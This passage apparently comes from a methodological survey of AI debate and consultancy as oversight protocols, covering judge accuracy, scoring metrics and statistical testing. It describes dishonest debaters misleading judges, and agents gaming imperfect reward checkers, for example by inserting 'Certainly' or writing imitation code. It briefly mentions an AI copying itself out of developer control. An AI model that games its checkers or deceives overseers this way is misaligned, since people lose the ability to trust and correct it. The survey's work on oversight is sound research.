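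To see why debates failed, the researchers read 24 transcripts in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 from the logic task PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Better debaters would not have helped much on this task. The 12 errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question, and in two, the honest debater argued badly. Two came from an inattentive judge, one came from a logical error, and one involved a question that could not be settled without outside information.

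Changes to the set-up made little difference. Cutting consultancies and debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did letting debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously. By default, each debater wrote four versions of every argument and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive, but using a single version did not reduce accuracy substantially. Giving the judge six worked examples brought no clear gain, and in debates on three tasks it left Gemma 7B unable to give a usable answer, probably because the text became too long. Written reasoning left the judge's accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, especially in debate, but randomising the order kept this from distorting the averages.

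Kenton and colleagues regard two of these results as mildly bad signs for debate as a training method. Picking the most persuasive of several arguments, a rough stand-in for training an agent to persuade, didn't make judges more accurate. Extra rounds didn't help either, though they should have if rebuttals expose false claims. However, trained debaters might use the later rounds better.

The researchers also compared debates between weaker and stronger debaters, so they did not have to choose a baseline. They ran 512 one-round debates among five debaters (four models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro entered twice, once with selection of arguments and once without). Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on tasks where a text was hidden from it. On tasks with nothing hidden, the choice of debater mattered less, perhaps because the judge relied less on what the debaters told it. The overall effect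 was smaller than the one Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY alone.

### When the agent chooses its side

In the open versions of consultancy and debate, the agent's choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% with nothing hidden and 71% with images. Open consultants persuaded judges about as often when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, so judges were very accurate when the consultant was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. In open debate, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

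The results for wrong choices come from a small part of the data. At those rates, the agent was wrong on roughly 46 questions with a hidden text, 102 with nothing hidden and 37 with images. These questions were probably also harder than average. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges did worse in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty. An assigned consultant has to defend wrong answers even to easy questions, where the judge can recognize them as wrong.

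Open debate used the same debates as the assigned version. The researchers only marked which debater was defending the model's own choice, so the debaters did not choose their sides. In future work, the researchers would like to let both debaters choose freely, even if they choose the same answer.

How often the agent is right determines which protocol has the higher overall accuracy. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the agent chooses correctly, *a* the judge's accuracy on those questions, and *b* its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Suppose that in consultancy the judge is right 95% of the time when the agent is right and 10% of the time when the agent is wrong. In debate, suppose the figures are 85% and 50%. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Kenton and colleagues observed.

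| Agent correct | Open consultancy | Open debate | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5 | 67.5 | 50 |
| 71% | 70.4 | 74.9 | 71 |
| 84% | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84 |
| 88% | 84.8 | 80.8 | 88 |
| 98% | 93.3 | 84.3 | 98 |

The judge behaves the same way in every row of the table, but the gap between debate and consultancy changes with how often the agent is right. Debate leads by 15 points in the top row, where the agent is right half the time, as in assigned consultancy. The two protocols tie when the agent is right 80% of the time, and debate trails by nine points in the bottom row. As agents improve, a benchmark that reports only overall accuracy will increasingly favour consultancy, even if debate remains far better at catching errors.

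As the last column illustrates, once the agent is right more than about 77% of the time, the judge in this example would score higher by accepting every answer than by listening to a debate. But a judge that accepts everything catches no errors, and it would be useless as a source of training rewards because right and wrong answers would earn the same reward. Accuracy should therefore be reported separately for right and wrong choices.

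The actual results only partly matched the example. On tasks with a hidden text, where the agent was right most often, open consultancy had the higher overall accuracy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, while weaker judges were still more accurate with open consultancy. The trade-off therefore depends on the judge as well as the agent.

### Equal effort

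A debate involves more model calls than a consultancy and usually gives the judge more to read, so some of its advantage may come from the extra calls and text. Kenton and colleagues limited each turn to 150 words, so over three rounds a judge read up to 900 words from two debaters but only 450 from a consultant. With four versions of each argument, the debaters also wrote 24 drafts per debate. The judge could question the consultant between rounds but not the debaters, which gave the consultant an advantage. Khan and colleagues had found that such questions did not improve debates.

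Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits to 1,500 characters per turn, of which 500 could be quotations, so that each round of consultancy could contain as much argument and evidence as a round of debate. Debates were only 68% as long as consultancies and revealed 61% as much of the story, yet judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate. Extra text therefore can't explain debate's lead in that study. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June, so the timing was less well matched.

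Experimenters have to decide which kind of effort to equalise. If people do the judging, their reading time is probably the scarcest resource, so word count matters most. If models do the judging, the total cost of the calls matters more. The same money could be spent in other ways, such as having the judge answer the question several times and taking the majority answer. A judge that is right 60% of the time would reach 73% with nine votes if its errors were independent. One model's repeated answers to the same question usually share errors, so the real gain would be smaller, but this baseline is cheap to run. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which models used a related technique, debating to improve their own reasoning. The debates did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

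Two consultants are a closer match for debate than one, because they also give the judge two cases to read. The one-round debates of Kenton and colleagues are close to this setup, since neither debater can answer the other. The judge in these debates reads at most 300 words, fewer than a consultant may write in three rounds. Cutting the number of rounds made no significant difference, so debate's lead over consultancy in that study apparently came from showing the judge both sides rather than from rebuttals or extra text.

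If proposer-critic debate were compared with two consultants, the second consultant would defend its own solution instead of assessing the first one. Elasky and colleagues tried this only in preliminary tests, to match the effort of generating answers. Their main comparison uses a single proposer, which isolates the critic's contribution but gives debate more model calls.

A single critique avoids most of that imbalance. In the format that Elasky and colleagues use, full debate takes six calls to the agent model (one for the solution, one for the critic's opening assessment and two for each side's speeches). Open consultancy takes three (one for the solution and two for speeches). A solution with one critique takes two, and in the three pairings where debate helped, it led to almost the same verdicts as full debate. The critique therefore beat consultancy with fewer calls, although a critic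 that reasons at length could still use more compute than a short speech. Anyone proposing a longer protocol should include this version in the comparison, because otherwise readers may credit the later rounds with what the first objection achieved.

Training the judge can also make a comparison unequal. Kenton and colleagues suspect that direct answering has a hidden advantage, because developers train and select models for answering questions far more than for judging debates, and they suggest training judges on debates. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports such an experiment on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the questions reduced to two options. Debate did not beat direct answering with prompting alone, but it did after the judge was trained on high-quality debates. To credit the protocol with such a gain, experimenters should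 give the judge in the direct-answering baseline as much training on similar questions, because the debate judge may otherwise have learned the subject rather than how to follow a debate.

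## Choosing the score

Most studies of debate report judge accuracy, but a judge can score well without supervising the agent at all. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show this with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer freely and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of GSM8K problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would also be right more than 90% of the time.

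### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an agent gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question. The agent argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. After each run, the judge gives a probability for the answer that the agent defended. The *agent score difference* is

log p(true) − log p(false)

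where p(true) is the judge's belief in the true answer after the first run, and p(false) is its belief in the false answer after the second. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in natural logarithms. Telling the truth pays, but only a little. The always-trusting judge gives a probability of 1 in both runs, so its score is zero. A negative score would mean that lying pays.

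The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In the coat example, a judge might give 0.8 to 75 euros after hearing a consultant defend that answer, and 0.6 to 80 euros after a consultant defends that one instead. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, however, both answers have a defender in either run, so the judge reads the same transcript. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the agent score difference contains the same information as the judge's belief in the correct answer.

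The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer a probability of zero. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore use a version based on the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcome. With *p* for p(true) and *q* for p(false), their formula is

−[(*p* − 1)² + *q*²] + [*p*² + (*q* − 1)²]

The squares cancel, which leaves 2(*p* − *q*). The score runs from −2 to 2, and the example with 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.4. The two versions can rank protocols differently because the logarithmic version depends on the ratio of the probabilities and the Brier version depends on their difference. A judge who gives 0.2 and 0.15 also scores 0.29 with logarithms, but only 0.1 with the Brier version.

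A good agent score difference doesn't guarantee good verdicts. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.4 to the agent's answer when it is true and 0.1 when it is false. If the judge picks whichever answer it considers more likely, it rejects the agent's answer both times and is right only half the time. But the protocol could still be useful for training, because the judge gives the agent's answer four times as much probability when it is true.

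### Extrapolating to stronger agents

An agent score difference describes the models in the experiment. To guess what would happen with stronger agents, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also calculate an *expected agent score*, which measures how well an agent persuades the judge overall. This score averages the agent's scores for the true and false answers, weighted by how often the agent would argue for each.

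These weights can be equal, as when the experimenter assigns sides at random. They can also depend on what pays. If *D* is the agent score difference, the agent argues for the true answer with probability

e^(*D*/*β*) / (1 + e^(*D*/*β*))

where *β* controls how strongly the agent responds to incentives. As *β* approaches zero, the agent always chooses the answer that earns more, and with a very large *β* it chooses at random. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, a *β* of 1 makes the agent tell the truth 57% of the time, and its expected score is −0.35 in logarithms.

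The researchers then plot the agent score difference against the expected agent score for several agents. If the line rises, more persuasive agents gain more from honesty, which suggests the protocol will keep working as agents improve.

The direction of the line can depend on *β*. Suppose that in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge's belief in the correct answer rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so the agent score difference rises from 0.85 to 2.20. With *β* at 1, the value the researchers used, the expected agent score rises from −0.61 to −0.33. With random sides, the expected score falls from −0.78 to −1.20. The judge's beliefs are the same in both calculations, so a rising line for debate is weak evidence about stronger agents. Ratings from matches between different debaters avoid this problem.

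### The demonstration on grade-school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their score in the calculator experiment described earlier, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They tested direct answering, consultancy, debate and Propaganda, a simplified model of RLHF in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions.

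The table gives averages for the Brier version. The expected judge score measures how accurate the judge's beliefs are, weighted by how often the agent would argue for each answer. Scores closer to zero are better. The slope shows how the agent score difference changes with the expected agent score.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.423 | −0.142 | 1.591 |
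| Debate, sequential, 2 turns | 1.387 | −0.151 | 1.960 |
| Debate, simultaneous, 2 turns | 1.383 | −0.158 | 0.674 |
| Debate, sequential, 4 turns | 1.366 | −0.156 | 1.130 |
| Direct answering | 1.235 | −0.238 | none |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 | 12.063 |
| Consultancy, judge starts, 2 turns | 0.367 | −0.545 | −1.709 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts, 2 turns | 0.348 | −0.562 | 6.822 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts, 4 turns | 0.327 | −0.629 | 1.870 |
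| Consultancy, judge starts, 4 turns | 0.283 | −0.626 | −7.164 |

All four versions of debate scored higher than direct answering, but only modestly. In direct answering and simultaneous debate, the judge's probabilities add up to 1, so the scores can be converted back into the probability the judge gave the correct answer. That probability averaged 0.81 with direct answering and about 0.85 after a simultaneous debate. The number of turns made no significant difference, perhaps because grade-school problems are too simple to need a long debate.

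Consultancy scored far below the judge alone. A consultant defending the true answer earned only 0.14 to 0.18 more belief than one defending the false answer, compared with 0.61 in Propaganda. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that asking the agent questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. However, the agents had different instructions. Consultants were told that the correctness of their arguments did not matter and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Propaganda agents got the debaters' instructions, which described an opponent arguing for the other answer. Either the questions or the instructions could have made the consultants more misleading.

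The slopes are too unstable to support predictions. The four versions of consultancy produced two rising and two falling lines, each based on five agents. If the slope for Propaganda held, Propaganda would overtake debate as agents improve, but five points are too few to justify that conclusion.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiment as a small demonstration. The score relies on models that argue truthfully or falsely when told to, and these models may lie less skilfully than one with its own reasons to deceive. The results may not extend to much stronger models, or to subjects without an answer key. An average can also hide rare disasters, such as a single piece of vulnerable code that lets an AI system copy itself out of its developer's control. The researchers suggest also looking at the questions with the worst agent score differences.

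### Macro-F1 and the mix of verdicts

In proposer-critic debate, the agent writes its own solution, so the share of correct solutions depends on the agent. Elasky and colleagues avoid plain accuracy because this share differs between their settings and because protocols change how readily a judge agrees. Consultancy in particular makes judges more likely to accept whatever the proposer wrote. If 60.5% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60.5% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never finds a wrong solution and its F1 score for "incorrect" is zero.

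In a forum discussion of the study, a reader objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who divide their verdicts evenly, even if they are guessing. Suppose half the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random. One returns "correct" half the time, so its F1 is 0.50 for each verdict and its macro-F1 is 0.50. The other returns "correct" 90% of the time. Its precision is 0.50 for each verdict, but its recall is 0.90 for "correct" and 0.10 for "incorrect". This gives F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.17, and a macro-F1 of about 0.40. A protocol could therefore raise macro-F1 by about ten points just by making a judge return "correct" less often.

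This effect explains little of debate's gain with the larger Qwen pair. The judge accepted about 86% of solutions in consultancy and 79% in debate, based on the error rates Elasky and colleagues published. Judges that accepted solutions at random at these rates would have scored 0.49 and 0.50, so the change in acceptance rate accounts for only about one point of the 14-point gain.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* avoids the objection altogether. It is the correlation between verdicts and ground truth, and Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over both accuracy and F1. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FN* the correct ones it rejects, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, and *FP* the wrong ones it accepts. The coefficient is

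(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. With 100 solutions, half of them correct, the judge who accepts half at random has 25 in each group, so the numerator is 25 × 25 − 25 × 25 = 0. For the judge who accepts 90%, it is 45 × 5 − 45 × 5 = 0. If a judge gives every solution the same verdict, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman set the coefficient to zero.

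### Scores that change with the agent

*Mind your prevalence!* shows that the numerator of the coefficient can also be written as the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, a difference called *Youden's J*. Like the Matthews coefficient, *J* is zero for any judge that guesses at random. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions. It equals (*J* + 1)/2, so it gives the same information as *J* on a scale from 0 to 1.

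Youden's J is closely related to the agent score difference. If a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, its average belief in true answers is the share of them it accepts, and the same holds for false answers. The Brier version of the agent score difference is then exactly 2*J*. The two measures can still differ in practice, because an agent that chooses its own answers tends to be wrong on harder questions, whereas assigning sides uses the same questions for true and false answers.

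The next table shows an invented judge who always accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Only the agent changes.

| Score | Agent right 50% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Researchers disagree about whether a score should change in this way. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that it shouldn't. They consider judges used to compare how often different models misbehave. If the real difference between two models is 10 points, a judge with a *J* of 0.6 will measure a difference of 6 points on average, whatever the models' true rates of misbehavior. In 100,000 simulated cases, choosing among three judges by balanced accuracy found the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1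 and 67.5% for accuracy. However, the simulated judges' error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so many of the judges were worse than guessing.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) instead consider the Matthews coefficient more reliable than either balanced accuracy or Youden's J. As the right-hand column shows, when the agent is right 95% of the time, only 27% of the judge's rejections are justified, because the agent produces few wrong solutions. Balanced accuracy can hide this, and someone who has to act on each rejection needs to know it. Balanced accuracy is therefore better for describing the judge, and the Matthews coefficient is better for describing how far one can trust its verdicts on a particular agent.

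For the larger Qwen pair, debate has the advantage whichever score is used, but the size of that advantage depends on the score. These figures are approximate because they come from rounded error rates.

| Score | Open consultancy | Proposer-critic debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.44 | 0.67 |

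### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Unlike these scores, *expected cost* lets the experimenter decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. It multiplies the share of solutions the judge wrongly accepts by a weight for that error, does the same for wrong rejections, and adds the two results. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends it over the Matthews coefficient.

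An example from Collot and colleagues shows why the relative harm of each type of error matters. Two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 replies, of which 83 contain one. The first judge misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms. The second misses 36 but raises only 69 false alarms. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and macro-F1, while the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. The first judge has the lower expected cost only if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because it catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms.

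The same calculation applies to the earlier invented example, in which judges accepted 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones in open consultancy, but 85% and 50% in open debate. If the agent is right 88% of the time, debate is better once accepting a wrong answer is about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the agent is right 98% of the time, accepting a wrong answer has to be more than 12 times as bad. A hospital might well consider a wrong diagnosis that bad, but a shop answering questions about prices probably wouldn't think the same of a wrong answer.

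When verdicts serve as training rewards, the harm from each kind of error is harder to estimate. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers is worse, because it teaches the agent that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting right answers only withholds a reward. Research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker scores each answer, partly supports this argument.

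If the checker's errors are random, Youden's J matters most. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how the probability *b* that an agent gives a wrong answer changes during training:

d*b*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *b*²(1 − *b*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer if *J* is positive, though more slowly when it is low, and become dominant if *J* is negative. Experiments with a small Qwen model on Python tasks showed the same turning point at zero. The balance between the two kinds of random error seems to matter less. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites results from that research in which a *J* of 0.3 led to a final score of 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for an accurate checker.

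Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate random errors. At each training step, they randomly chose 20% of problems and inverted the test results for all of the model's attempts at them. The average score stayed within one point of the score from training with accurate tests, although the uncertainty allows a loss of almost three points. When models replaced the tests, the results depended heavily on the checker. The best score was 0.87 with a 30B checker and 0.70 with a 4B checker, compared with 0.90 with the real tests.

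In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested consistent errors, which an agent can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained models on sums with decimals, using a checker that made particular errors. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and became about as accurate as those trained with a perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word but kept calculating, and their accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models wrote imitation code with invented results. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with a perfect checker.

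The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the agent later produced more of the answers that fooled it. A judge's macro-F1, Matthews coefficient or *J* on a fixed set of solutions has the same limitation. Experimenters who use a judge for training should therefore also look for patterns in the wrong answers it accepts.

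Consistent errors do not always lead to disaster. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on a real set of program tests that let some faulty programs through. Training did not increase the share of reward that came from programs the tests should have rejected. But close to half of this undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks. An average over all tasks would have hidden this pattern.

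### Confidence and thresholds

If a judge gives probabilities, experimenters can also check its *calibration*. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives 70% are correct 70% of the time. To test this, experimenters group verdicts by stated confidence and compare each group with the answer key. Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. If half the answers it judges are correct, a judge that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

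The Brier and logarithmic scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Under either score, a judge who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting 70%. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors much more severely. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, while the two-answer Brier penalty rises only from 1.62 to 1.96.

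Calibrated probabilities also let experimenters set a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong answer does harm *a* and rejecting a right one does harm *r*, accepting an answer is better when its probability of being correct exceeds *a*/(*a* + *r*). With *a* four times as large as *r*, the threshold is 80%. If the probabilities aren't calibrated, experimenters can choose the threshold from labelled examples instead. The judge who gave 0.4 to a true answer and 0.1 to a false one would separate them correctly with a threshold of 0.25. Collot and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, and advise against using the same examples for the final evaluation, because that would make the result look too good.

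### Matching the score to the purpose

| Purpose | Main score | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare protocols with assigned sides | Accuracy | Direct answering |
| Catch an agent's errors before anyone relies on its work | Expected cost | Both error rates and the agent's own accuracy |
| Reward an agent in training | Agent score difference, or Youden's J if the agent chooses its answer | Patterns in wrong acceptances and the worst questions |
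| Measure differences between agents | Balanced accuracy | The judge's error rates for each agent |
| Summarise yes-or-no verdicts on one agent's work | Matthews coefficient | The share of correct solutions |
| Use the judge's stated confidence | Brier or logarithmic score | Calibration |

Some studies of training also report performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between a weak and a strong baseline that a method closes. Experimenters should choose their score before seeing the results. They should also publish how many right and wrong solutions the judge accepted and rejected under each protocol. Readers can use those four numbers to calculate every score for yes-or-no verdicts in this table and to decide for themselves how heavily to weight each kind of error. If the judge gives probabilities, experimenters should publish the individual probabilities as well.

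## Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose a judge answers 90 of 128 questions correctly after reading debates and 84 of the same questions correctly alone. Debate leads by 70% to 66%, but the difference is only six questions, and another 128 questions could easily reverse it. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions per task, so this problem also affects published results.

### What a sample can show

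If a judge is right on a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of its accuracy is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. With 70% accuracy on 128 questions, the standard error is 4.1 points and the interval runs from about 62% to 78%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

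Comparing two protocols takes more questions, because both scores are uncertain. Experimenters usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the real difference is as large as they assume. The number of questions they need is

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*²/*δ*²

where *δ* is the assumed difference. If each protocol gets its own questions, *σ*² is *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). For accuracies of 67.5% and 72.5%, that comes to 0.42, and each protocol needs about 1,300 questions.

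If both protocols face the same questions, *σ*² is *d* − *δ*², where *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one protocol leads to the right verdict. With *d* at 20%, about 620 questions are enough. Pairing helps because some questions are hard under either protocol, and that shared difficulty cancels out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns about combining a standard calculator for separate samples with a correction for pairing. With three of the five tools he checked, this shortcut gives only half the right number (515 questions instead of 1,028 in his example).

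The same formula gives the smallest difference that a sample can detect with 80% power, in percentage points.

| Questions | Separate samples | Same questions, one protocol right on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 11 |
| 384 | 9 | 6 |
| 640 | 7 | 5 |
| 976 | 6 | 4 |

The first three rows match the image task, the three hidden-text tasks and the five tasks with nothing hidden in the study by Kenton and colleagues. If debate and direct answering gave different results on a fifth of the questions, the comparison on the image task could easily have missed a ten-point advantage. The finding of "no significant difference" on images is therefore weak evidence about whether debate helps there.

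Testing on extra questions can be cheap. Elasky and colleagues estimate that a debate cost about 6 cents with the larger Qwen pair and $1.55 with the Opus pair, excluding the cost of the initial solution. But the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has only 120 puzzles, so a bigger budget would not have given them more puzzles to test.

### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

Kenton and colleagues tested differences between protocols with a *paired permutation test*. Suppose that, in the opening example, debate alone led to the right verdict on 16 questions and direct answering alone did on ten. If the protocols were equally good, each of those 26 results would have been equally likely to go the other way. A program therefore flips a coin for every question, swaps the two protocols' results if it lands heads, and recalculates the difference. Kenton and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value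 is the share of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

Here the p-value is about 0.33, so the six-question lead is no evidence for debate. To reach p < 0.05, debate would have needed to win 19 of the 26 questions, a lead of about nine points.

Elasky and colleagues used a *paired bootstrap*, which suits macro-F1 because that score is not an average over questions. The program draws 976 problems at random from the original 976, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each problem comes with its verdicts under both protocols. The program calculates the difference in macro-F1 between the protocols, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

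| Agent and judge | Gain from debate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | < 0.001 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 0.930 |

The first two gains are equal, but the Gemini interval is more than twice as wide because it comes from about 120 puzzles instead of nearly 1,000 programs.

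Testing many differences makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's correction limits this risk by comparing the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For the five gains above, the first three thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.017, and all three successful pairings pass. However, the study makes about 30 comparisons, and Elasky and colleagues leave it to readers to correct across all of them. The simplest such correction divides 0.05 by 30, which gives a threshold of 0.0017, and the Opus result would miss it.

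In the study by Kenton and colleagues, GPT-3.5's gain over direct answering with nothing hidden (p = 0.037) also fails Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Even if we count only the two informative judges, the correction's first threshold is 0.025.

Experimenters can also weaken a correction by leaving out comparisons they don't want to report. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids this by running every pairwise comparison and correcting for all of them. It offers Holm's method and the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results.

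### Repeated debates and related questions

In the experiment with fictional continents, each judge's 318 verdicts came from only 106 questions, with three debates on each. If a question is confusing, all three debates on it are likely to go wrong. With *m* debates per question and a correlation of *r* between their results, the verdicts are worth only

*nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, where *n* is the number of questions. If *r* is 0.5, the 318 verdicts are worth 159. The true number may be lower still, because all the questions concern just three invented continents.

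The simplest remedy is to average the results for each question and then calculate the standard error across questions. Kenton and colleagues did this when they ran the same question with the answers in both orders.

Repeating debates removes some noise, since a model can argue well once and badly the next time. In an example by Miller, where questions range evenly from hopeless to trivial, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. In that case, four debates per question would make the confidence interval 29% narrower, while four times as many questions would make it 50% narrower for about the same money.

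Setting a model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero is no substitute for asking each question several times. A judge that is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another would then always be right on the first and always wrong on the second. Its repeated answers would agree perfectly, but its accuracy would vary more between questions. Miller advises against a temperature of zero for this reason.

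Different questions can also be related, for example when they concern the same story. Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for this:

√[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions, *i* and *j*, from the same text. If scores on questions about the same text tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the clustered error is larger than the ordinary one. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. A bootstrap can account for the same clustering by drawing whole texts instead of single questions.

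Questions can also cluster by subject. Kotawala looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Even when he treated the questions as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to detect with 80% power. The number rose to six after he grouped the questions by subject.

### Why more questions can't replace more model pairs

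The intervals for the five pairings show how much each gain could vary with new questions and the same models. Anyone using debate with other models also needs to know how much the gain varies between pairings. The five gains average 9.0 points, with a standard deviation of 7.7. If we treat the pairings as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average gain is about −0.6 to 18.5 points, which includes zero even though three of the five results are highly significant on their own.

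More questions would barely narrow that interval because, judging by the published intervals, noise from the choice of questions accounts for only about a sixth of the variance between the five gains. Even with unlimited questions, the margin would shrink only from 9.6 points to about 8.7. Testing twenty pairings instead of five would reduce it to 3.6, if the gains varied as much.

This calculation is rough because the pairings aren't a random sample, one model appears in two of them, and the gains fall into two groups instead of spreading around an average. The same reasoning applies to subjects. Kenton and colleagues had only one image task, so from ten thousand more of its questions they would have learned more about that dataset but little about image tasks in general.

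A *mixed-effects model* can estimate several kinds of variation at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses one in which each score depends on the model, the group the question belongs to, and leftover noise. An oversight benchmark could add terms for the judge, the agent and the subject. But with only five pairings, the estimate of how much they differ would be very uncertain.

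### Quirks of the judge

A larger sample does nothing about a judge's habits. It only measures the distorted score more precisely.

If the correct answer always comes first, a judge that favours first answers looks more accurate than it is. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they showed a question only once, so it mattered that their main procedure judged each question in both orders. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order instead. They found that judging both orders left accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced the variance, so they consider randomising enough.

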